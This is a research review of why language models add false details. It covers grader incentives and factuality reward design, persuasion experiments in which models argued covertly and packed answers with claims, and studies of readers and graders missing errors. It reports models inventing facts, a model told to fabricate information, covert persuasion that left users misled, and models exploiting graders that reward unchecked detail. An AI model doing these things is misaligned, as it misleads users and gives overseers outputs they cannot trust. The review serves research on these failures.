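The incentive to guess also explains invented answers to direct questions better than it explains unrequested detail in long answers. The paper suggests counting a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood. Under that rule, adding an uncertain detail to an otherwise complete answer could only lower its expected score. A grader who prefers detail is a more likely cause of the unrequested detail.

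### Reasoning models

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini reports that o3 made more claims than its predecessor o1, both accurate and inaccurate. On PersonQA, which asks for facts about people, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 16% for o1, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. On SimpleQA, the difference was minor. Because these tests ask for single facts, o3 may have made more claims mostly by attempting more questions, not by adding more detail to each answer.

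Comparisons on long answers are more relevant to this question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* compared two open reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on six sets of questions.

| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |

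QwQ made more supported claims than Qwen, but by a rough calculation it also made about twice as many unsupported ones. DeepSeek-R1 did worse on both measures. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning for these models focused on mathematics and programming and neglected factual accuracy, but they didn't test this.

Later models show that the problem isn't inherent to reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less. In the August 2025 figures given earlier, gpt-5-thinking made far fewer false claims per response than o3, mainly because a smaller share of its claims were false.

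### Rewarding accuracy instead

If graders cause false details by rewarding answers without checking them, rewarding factual precision is an obvious fix, though on its own it can favour answers that say very little. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns of this, and the effect appeared in its imitation stage, where the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write ten answers to each question and trained it on the most precise one. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

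Reinforcement learning with precision as the only reward raised supported claims to 30.0 per answer and cut unsupported ones from 22.1 to 10.1, but it had a different side effect. An AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 43.5% of the time, apparently because some of the facts were less relevant. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

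The researchers therefore designed a reward with three parts. For an answer with $F$ supported claims out of $T$, it is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B.$$

The first part is close to precision. The second rewards detail, but each extra supported claim adds less than the one before. $B$ is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, so it discourages irrelevant facts. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights of detail and relevance.

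With more weight on detail ($\lambda$), a model can be less sure of a claim and still expect a higher reward for adding it. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, ignoring relevance, another claim raises the expected reward at $\lambda = 0$ only if it has more than a 73% chance of being supported. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold falls to 65%.

| Reward | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Preferred to original |
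|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In the last two rows, a tenfold increase in the weight on detail added about 11 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones. Precision stayed the same, so the answers contained more false or unsupported claims but not a larger share of them. The judge also rated the result lower. For their main model, the researchers rewarded precision and relevance and gave detail no weight.

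The study used the same claim-checking method, VeriScore, for the reward and the evaluation, though with different AI models running it. No people checked the results, so some of the improvement could come from the trained model learning what VeriScore accepts.

### Rewarding specific answers

Cohen and colleagues wanted models to answer more specifically when they could do so correctly. If someone asks where Barack Obama was born, "United States" and "Honolulu" are both true, but the second is more useful. In their reward scheme, a correct answer earns $1/\sqrt{j}$, where $j$ is its level of detail and level 1 is the most specific, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1 point.

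This reward doesn't favour detail at any price. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that the answers at levels 1 and 2 are right, the more specific answer has the higher expected reward when

$$2p_1 - 1 > \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)p_2 - 1,$$

or when $p_1/p_2$ is above about 0.85. A model that is 90% sure of the country but only 70% sure of the city should therefore name the country.

The training before this stage is less careful. If the model gives a correct but coarse answer, it learns to imitate a more specific one, and nothing checks whether the model knows the added detail. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this could encourage the model to make up details. If its answer is wrong, it learns to say that it doesn't know, which discourages making them up.

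The full procedure reduced errors. On GRANOLA questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 74.8%, and its informativeness score rose from 53.4 to 64.2. On TriviaQA, it got 53.5% right and 46.5% wrong before training. The reported precision and recall imply that after training it got 47.2% right and about 20% wrong, and declined to answer the remaining third. So on ordinary quiz questions, most of the improvement came from declining to answer, which also meant fewer correct answers.

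Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 of the trained models' mistakes. In 84% of them, the original model had been wrong too. In another 13%, the trained model's answer was much longer than the original's, and the researchers suspect it had learned to treat longer answers as more informative.

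## What happens when a model is told to pack its answer with facts?

A user or developer can also push a model toward detail by telling it in the prompt to give more facts. Some of the best evidence on the effects comes from research on political persuasion, because researchers measured in the same conversations how many claims a model made, how accurate they were, and how they affected the reader.

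In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade UK adults on 707 political issues. One was whether the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Across the three experiments, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times.

Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

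### The instruction to use facts

The researchers instructed every model to persuade the user without revealing that goal, then added one of eight strategies at random. Some prompts told the model to tell stories, appeal to the user's moral values, or listen before arguing, and a basic one only told it to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt told it to lead with evidence, cite specific studies and experts, and "focus on NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of". Because the strategies were assigned at random, systematic differences in the number or accuracy of a model's claims must come from the prompt.

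GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. Some claims that failed may have been exaggerated or hard to confirm rather than plainly false.

To validate this procedure, two professional fact-checkers checked 198 messages. Their average ratings correlated with the AI's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. But all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the more accurate models in the study, so it is less clear how well the AI checker rated messages from the other models.

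### Three times the claims, five times the errors

In the third experiment, models made 21.8 claims per conversation with the information prompt and 4.3 with the basic one. The table compares the information prompt with the average of the other seven prompts. The last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the average number of claims by the average share that were inaccurate.

| Model | Claims per conversation, other prompts → information | Accurate | Inaccurate claims per conversation (estimate) |
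|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 2.0 → 10.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 1.5 → 6.2 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 0.3 → 1.7 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 3.5 → 19.4 |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 8.0 → 21.2 | 70% → 56% | 2.3 → 9.4 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024, second experiment | 2.8 → 11.6 | 82% → 73% | 0.5 → 3.1 |

With the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made three times as many claims and about five times as many inaccurate ones. If its accuracy had stayed at 78%, it would have made about six inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 10.5. So roughly half of the increase came from the extra claims and half from the drop in accuracy.

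The same arithmetic gives an error rate for the extra claims. It is about 46% for the March GPT-4o, 17% for the older version and 72% for Grok-3. In Zhao and colleagues' biographies, where the prompt asked only for more words, the extra claims had an error rate of about 10.5%. (As with the biographies, these are averages over different texts, so the information prompt may also have made the first few claims less accurate.)

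The prompt's wording is a likely reason for the larger drop. A model writing a longer biography can include any facts about the person. The information prompt required evidence that the user probably hadn't heard of, in support of a position the researchers had assigned. Models tend to be least reliable on little-known facts, as Min and colleagues found with biographies of obscure people. But the prompt changed both the number and the kind of claims, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

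The models were also trying to persuade people rather than answer questions. That can't explain the drop by itself, because they were doing the same under the other seven prompts. But a model defending a position may use striking statistics more readily than one answering a neutral question, so the drop could be smaller in ordinary use.

The bottom two rows give reason to be careful with the exact percentages. GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o were tested in both the second and third experiments and made similar numbers of claims in each, but their accuracy was 8 to 16 points lower in the second. Since both models did worse, the cause may be a difference between the experiments, such as in the fact-checking, rather than the models. But the information prompt lowered accuracy in every row, so that finding doesn't depend on comparing experiments.

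### More claims don't always mean lower accuracy

You can't predict a model's accuracy from the number of claims alone. With the information prompt, the older GPT-4o made 10.9 claims per conversation, and 84% were accurate. With the other prompts, the March version made slightly fewer claims, 9.4, but only 78% were accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues treat these two versions as models of the same size that differ only in their later training. Overall, the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its claims were 12.5 percentage points less likely to be accurate. OpenAI hasn't published enough about that training to show which part caused these differences.

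The researchers also trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 to be persuasive. In one method, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second AI model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.3 points of persuasion, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The second model had learned to predict changes in people's opinions, so nothing in the selection rewarded accuracy. Graders that reward a detailed answer without checking it have the same weakness.

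The other method was imitation, in which the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This also added 0.42 claims per conversation, but accuracy rose by 4.9 points, possibly because many of the example conversations came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than Llama. Imitation made no significant difference to persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what someone could achieve by choosing the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations that it predicted would be most persuasive:

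| | All conversations | Most persuasive 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (estimate) | 0.9 | 6.8 |

Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier version of the paper, from July 2025, reported 22.1 claims per conversation for the most persuasive ones, with 29.7% of the claims inaccurate. By either version's figures, someone who aimed only to persuade would get about seven times as many inaccurate claims as in an average conversation, without asking for any false ones.

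### Did the false claims do the persuading?

Conversations with more claims were generally more persuasive. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in agreement. One exception was a prompt in the third experiment that told models to stress what other people believe. It produced about 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the basic prompt, but was slightly less persuasive.

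Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether invented facts are more persuasive than real ones, which might explain the link, since a model can invent whatever facts best suit its argument. They told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

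This was a weak test because the instruction to fabricate hardly changed what the model wrote. With the information prompt, models in that experiment made about nine claims per conversation, so an increase of 2.5 percentage points is only about one extra inaccurate claim in every four conversations. Even if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, so few would barely have changed the average persuasive effect.

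The researchers' other test used all the combinations of model, prompt and training. For each one, they related the average change in opinion to the average number of claims, $N$, and the average number of inaccurate claims, $F$:

$$\text{change in opinion} = a + bN + cF.$$

Here $b$ is the effect associated with an accurate claim, and $b + c$ is the effect associated with an inaccurate one. If inaccurate claims were more persuasive than accurate ones, $c$ would be positive. It was negative in all four sets of conversations, and statistically significantly so in two. In the third experiment, $b$ was 0.31 and $c$ was −0.30, so an accurate claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points and an inaccurate one with almost none.

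Those figures are correlations and may partly reflect which models were in the experiment. Grok-3 made the most inaccurate claims and was also less persuasive than GPT-4.5, possibly for unrelated reasons. But neither test showed that inaccurate claims helped persuade people. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many facts, as Hackenburg and colleagues cautiously conclude.

### Newer models against expert persuaders

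The models in those experiments date from early 2025 or before. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On policy questions, they gave every model the information prompt and compared the models with human persuaders, who included members of the public, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

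The AI models were more persuasive than every group of humans and made far more claims, about 37 per conversation compared with about three for the debaters. The debaters' figure is inferred from a later coaching programme, which added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase.

To test whether this volume explained the advantage, the researchers limited some AI conversations to human speed and length. The models then wrote about 55 words per message instead of 294 and took about a minute and a half to reply. The number of claims fell from about 37 to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters. Those debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, so the number of claims can't be the only thing that matters.

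The limit also reduced the number of words more than the number of claims, so the shorter answers had more claims per word. Conversations in both conditions lasted about six and a half turns, so the models wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation without the limit and 350 with it. That is one claim for every 52 words without the limit and one for every 29 with it. A model that has to be brief seems to drop much of the surrounding explanation before it drops the facts.

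The 2026 results are less reassuring about false claims than the 2025 ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If only accurate claims had worked, their number should have been the better predictor. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The two sets of results differ on whether a false claim persuades as well as a true one, but neither suggests that it persuades better.

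### What participants noticed

After each conversation in the 2026 experiments, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". If participants could spot factual errors, these ratings should have been higher in conversations with a larger share of inaccurate claims. The correlation was only 0.05, meaning that differences in accuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in the ratings.

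Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Similarly, in the 2025 experiments, when Grok-3 was given the information prompt, participants' average agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot" rose from 66 to 75 out of 100, while the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 73% to 45%.

The near-zero correlation probably slightly understates how well people notice errors. An AI checker scored the claims, and any mistakes it made would weaken the correlation even if participants had judged perfectly. The question also covered a whole conversation, so someone who spotted one wrong figure among 37 claims might have considered it an honest mistake rather than lying. And participants were there to discuss a policy rather than to look for errors, so the result doesn't show how well they would have done if they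 had tried. Experiments on readers' trust can test that more directly.

Most people who read a chatbot's answer aren't looking for errors. The researchers suggest that participants may also have had less opportunity to evaluate the AI's arguments critically because its long messages arrived in under a second.

The models differed widely in accuracy. Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, who made far fewer claims, and others were far less accurate. All the models were given the same instruction to provide information, so asking a model for facts doesn't have to fill its answer with errors. But participants' impressions would have done little to help them tell the accurate models from the inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy it.

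## Do readers trust a detailed answer more, and do they notice its errors?

The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments discussed politics, and nobody asked them to check facts. Other researchers have asked people directly how likely a statement is to be true, or whether a model's answer is right. Psychologists asked such questions about human speakers' statements long before chatbots existed, and they found several ways detail makes a statement more convincing.

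### Details that fit the story

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described an invented woman named Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and cared about discrimination and social justice. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

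Experts make the same mistake. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average (geometric mean). Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high, although adding the invasion could not make the forecast more likely.

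Tversky and Kahneman conclude that an added detail makes a claim seem more likely when it matches a stereotype or supplies a cause. When they left out Linda's description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the feminist bank teller as less probable than the bank teller. In another problem, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the error. A lawyer can similarly make a case more convincing by guessing at a motive, even though the guess makes the full account less probable.

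This could make a false detail in an AI answer more believable if it fits the subject, such as an invented reason for a politician's resignation. It doesn't explain why anyone would believe that Einstein was born on 10 March, since that date fits him no better than any other.

### Did people misread the question?

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many people who fail the Linda problem aren't reasoning badly. In everyday speech, "probable" can also mean plausible or conceivable, and a feminist bank teller is the more plausible character. They gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. The students then explained "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know the word. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility".

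Another 20 students estimated how many of 200 women were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None estimated that there were more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Part of the improvement came from asking for an estimate instead of a ranking, but Hertwig and Gigerenzer judged from other experiments that this part was less than half.

They attribute the misreading to Grice's maxims. Listeners expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant, but Linda's description is irrelevant to the mathematical question. In a further experiment, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, which gave the description a purpose. Of these students, 59% then broke the rule, compared with 88% of those who went straight to the probability question.

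But a misread word can't fully explain this error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% still picked the feminist bank teller. In a dice game with real money, where the question never mentioned probability, 65% bet on a six-roll sequence when they could have bet on just its last five rolls. The shorter sequence would have won every time the longer one did.

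This dispute matters less than it may seem for someone reading a chatbot's answer. Few readers estimate a probability for each claim. They are more likely to ask whether the claim sounds right, and on both accounts a fitting detail makes it sound better. Hertwig and Gigerenzer object to calling this effect a fallacy, but a reader who relies on the detail can still be misled.

### Detail as a sign of knowledge

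People also judge speakers by how precise their answers are. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes an experiment in which 187 undergraduates read answers to ten questions and estimated how confident the person answering had been. The students thought people who gave precise answers, such as "2,611 miles", were more confident than people who gave round ones, such as "2,600 miles". Volunteers choosing advisers also preferred the more precise ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*.

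Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that consumers consider an estimate more precise, and have more confidence in it, when it is given in finer units.

Detail in court testimony can have a large effect, but only under some conditions. Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes a 1989 experiment by Bell and Loftus in which students read about a criminal case with two conflicting witnesses. The defence witness testified that the defendant was not the culprit. In one version, this witness recalled the culprit dropping "a few store items", and in another, "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi".

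When the prosecution witness admitted to not remembering the items, 47% of the students convicted after reading the vague version of the defence witness's testimony, and 6% after reading the detailed version. The students also thought the defence witness remembered the culprit's face better when the testimony was more detailed. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the extra detail had no significant effect.

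The contrast between the witnesses therefore seems to have mattered more than the detail alone. Someone reading a single chatbot answer has no vaguer answer to contrast it with, unlike someone comparing two chatbots or employed to score their answers. Bell also notes that four later studies found no significant effect of minor details on how honest a person seemed. Detail can be a misleading cue even with human witnesses. In a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe, people who identified the culprit correctly remembered peripheral details *less* accurately than those who didn't.

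### Does the cue still work with a language model?

Trusting people who give details is often reasonable. Someone who saw an event usually knows more details than someone who didn't, and a liar who invents a time and place gives others something to check. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision provided information that people's stated confidence did not. The students in the study by Goldsmith and colleagues, described earlier, also chose exact answers more often when they knew more.

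The strength of this evidence depends on how differently a speaker behaves with and without knowledge. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{knows} \mid \text{detail})}{P(\text{doesn't know} \mid \text{detail})} = \frac{P(\text{knows})}{P(\text{doesn't know})} \times \frac{P(\text{detail} \mid \text{knows})}{P(\text{detail} \mid \text{doesn't know})}.$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a witness knows the date of an event. If she gives an exact date 80% of the time when she knows it and 20% of the time when she doesn't, then hearing an exact date raises the chance that she knows it from 50% to 80%. Now suppose a language model gives an exact date 99% of the time when it has reliable information and 90% of the time when it doesn't. An exact date from this model raises the chance that it has reliable information only from 50% to 52%.

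These numbers are invented, but PaLM 2 behaved much like the second speaker in Yona and colleagues' tests, where it rarely gave a coarser answer. A model can produce an exact date as easily as a year, so unless it has been trained to give less detail when it is unsure, its detail is weak evidence of knowledge.

A good model's details can still be trustworthy. If 99% of its claims are true, a reader who believes all of them will rarely be wrong. But the level of detail won't help the reader find the 1% that are false.

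Readers might learn to ignore precision when it comes from a machine. *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013) reports three studies in which a price like $29.75 influenced people's later estimates more than $30 did, but only when it came from a person. When people thought an automated procedure had produced the number, its precision had no influence. A chatbot is an automated procedure that converses like a person, so readers might either ignore its precision or be influenced by it as they would be by a person's.

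### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers can judge a model's answers. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

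The researchers also measured each model's own confidence as the probability it assigned to its answer or, for the trivia questions, to the statement that its answer was true. They then compared how well the model's confidence and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect judgement gives 1.

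| Model | Answers that were right | AUC, model's own confidence | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' explanations left out useful information the models had about their own reliability. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. The experiment may exaggerate this overconfidence, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, but that doesn't explain why readers were so bad at judging which answers were right.

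These 122 readers saw the models' ordinary explanations. For the other 179, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34 words. A third version contained no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

Readers were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But the extra text didn't improve their judgement. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no difference.

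Few participants knew enough to do better than the model. On the multiple-choice questions, they also had to give their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Wording that matched the model's own confidence did make readers noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this match by keeping only the cases in which low-confidence answers were worded as unsure and high-confidence answers as sure. Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, probably because a reader who learns that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know the right one.

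### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of adding an explanation, links to sources, or both to a bare answer. Each of their 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity AI. Theta was right on half the questions. Participants could click on its links but were told not to search the web themselves.

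The first two columns of results below show how often participants gave the right answer. The last two are calculated by combining the first two, for a system that is right half the time, like Theta, and for one that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would treat its answers the same way.

| Theta's response | Theta right | Theta wrong | Overall, system 50% right | Overall, system 90% right |
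|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made participants follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. The increase was clear when Theta was right, but when it was wrong, participants' accuracy fell by less than five points, which by a rough calculation could be chance. Explanations also made participants more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta's answer was wrong, 28% wanted to ask one if they had seen an explanation, compared with 65% if they hadn't.

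The last column shows why detail that increases trust isn't always bad for the reader. If a system is usually right, people gain more from accepting its correct answers than they lose by accepting its errors. If they accepted every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time, they would do even better, because they would also be right 90% of the time, but they would catch none of its errors.

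Sources worked differently from explanations. Adding sources to an answer without an explanation raised accuracy both when Theta was right and when it was wrong, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful in general, so the links probably don't explain the whole difference. The sources in the experiment were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which model citations aren't always.

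Detail can expose an error as well as hide it. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. For example, an explanation from Theta included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. A reader could catch this mistake without knowing anything about Brazil, but only because the explanation included the figures.

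When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted it, participants gave the right answer 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. So some people noticed the contradiction, but about 70% still went along with the wrong answer. The comparison rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in more than consistency.

Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones. The 17% and 22% in the table would probably be higher for ordinary questions.

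### Arguments for and against an answer

If an explanation persuades people because it gives only one side, adding the other side might help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem.

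Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 each also saw one type of explanation: the model's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
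|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. With arguments for and against, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. The summary had the same effect, but smaller. However, each figure in the table is based on only about 100 judgements, so even the largest gap in the last column, 58.0% against 46.9%, could be chance.

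Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces increase false trust, but their measure of it, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, doesn't support this. That share was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, compared with 43.9% for those who saw a one-sided argument and 40.9% for those who saw arguments on both sides. The one-sided argument led people to accept slightly more wrong answers than no explanation did, but also many more right ones, which lowered the share.

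Participants' ratings of helpfulness were a poor guide to what helped them judge answers correctly. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, more than any other type. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

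In three separate studies, Steyvers, Kim and Palod, each with colleagues, added text to an answer, which increased its reasons, facts and length all at once. None of the studies compares a specific answer with a vaguer one of the same length, so they can't show how much of the extra trust comes from detail. They also tested answers that were wrong as a whole. Someone reading a biography that is accurate except for the birth date isn't trying to decide whether that date is right, and may never consider it. These experiments therefore don't measure how often readers notice a false detail, and that rate could well be lower than the rate at which people rejected wrong answers.

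### Does the wording give a warning?

Readers could still protect themselves if models hedged when their answers were likely to be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often five open models hedged without being asked to. The models, which included Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, answered 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and a version that didn't say who or what it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

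The models used no hedge, such as "I think" or "might", in 75.3% of their wrong answers. The figure ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but the difference was too small to help readers much in telling wrong answers from right ones. The wording scored 0.56 on the AUC scale that Steyvers and colleagues used.

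The published figures imply that about 44% of all the answers were wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, so a hedge was a useful warning to readers. But 40% of unhedged answers were also wrong, only slightly less than the overall rate, so the lack of a hedge was hardly any reassurance.

The models also seldom warned readers when a question lacked information and they had to guess. They asked for the missing information in about a third of these cases and answered most of the rest. Of those answers, 52% were wrong. The wrong answers contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to clear questions (27.3% and 22.3%, respectively). Only 5.7% of the answers began by stating an assumption or noting that information was missing.

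Models probably hedge more in ordinary use than they did in this experiment, because here they were told to answer concisely. The raters also counted plain statements as unhedged, and only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". Most of the errors were plainly worded, much like the correct answers.

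## Do human and AI graders catch false details?

A grader's mistake does more damage than a single reader's because developers use graders' scores to choose between models and to train them. Unlike ordinary readers, graders can have instructions, time, and a correct answer to compare with. How many false details they catch depends heavily on which of these they get.

### People who score answers

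In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three researchers evaluated answers from four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat) in three rounds. In the first two, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness and relevance. In the third, they only had to report errors, and the prompts contained traps, such as a question about a summit that never took place.

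Dense answers and answers with many references tended to get higher scores, even when the references were irrelevant or led nowhere. One answer was clear and complete, but an evaluator complained that "the data is not fully justified as the response is too brief". DeepSeek's plan for a train journey to a meeting got mostly positive ratings, although it cited no source for its choice of train. The evaluators also disagreed with each other. When they rated the relevance of one answer to the train question, one evaluator gave the lowest score because the answer contained no actual timetable, another gave a middling score for much the same reason, and the third gave the highest score without comment.

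In the third round, the chatbots had to describe changes made by a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. Gemini correctly said that the charter doesn't exist but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported this. They may have felt that the correction was enough.

The panel was very small, and the evaluators belonged to the research team. Oliveira and colleagues describe patterns and examples but don't count how many errors went unnoticed. The long answers also differed from the short ones in much more than length, so some may have deserved their higher scores. But the evaluators missed errors even though they were academics who knew the purpose of the study.

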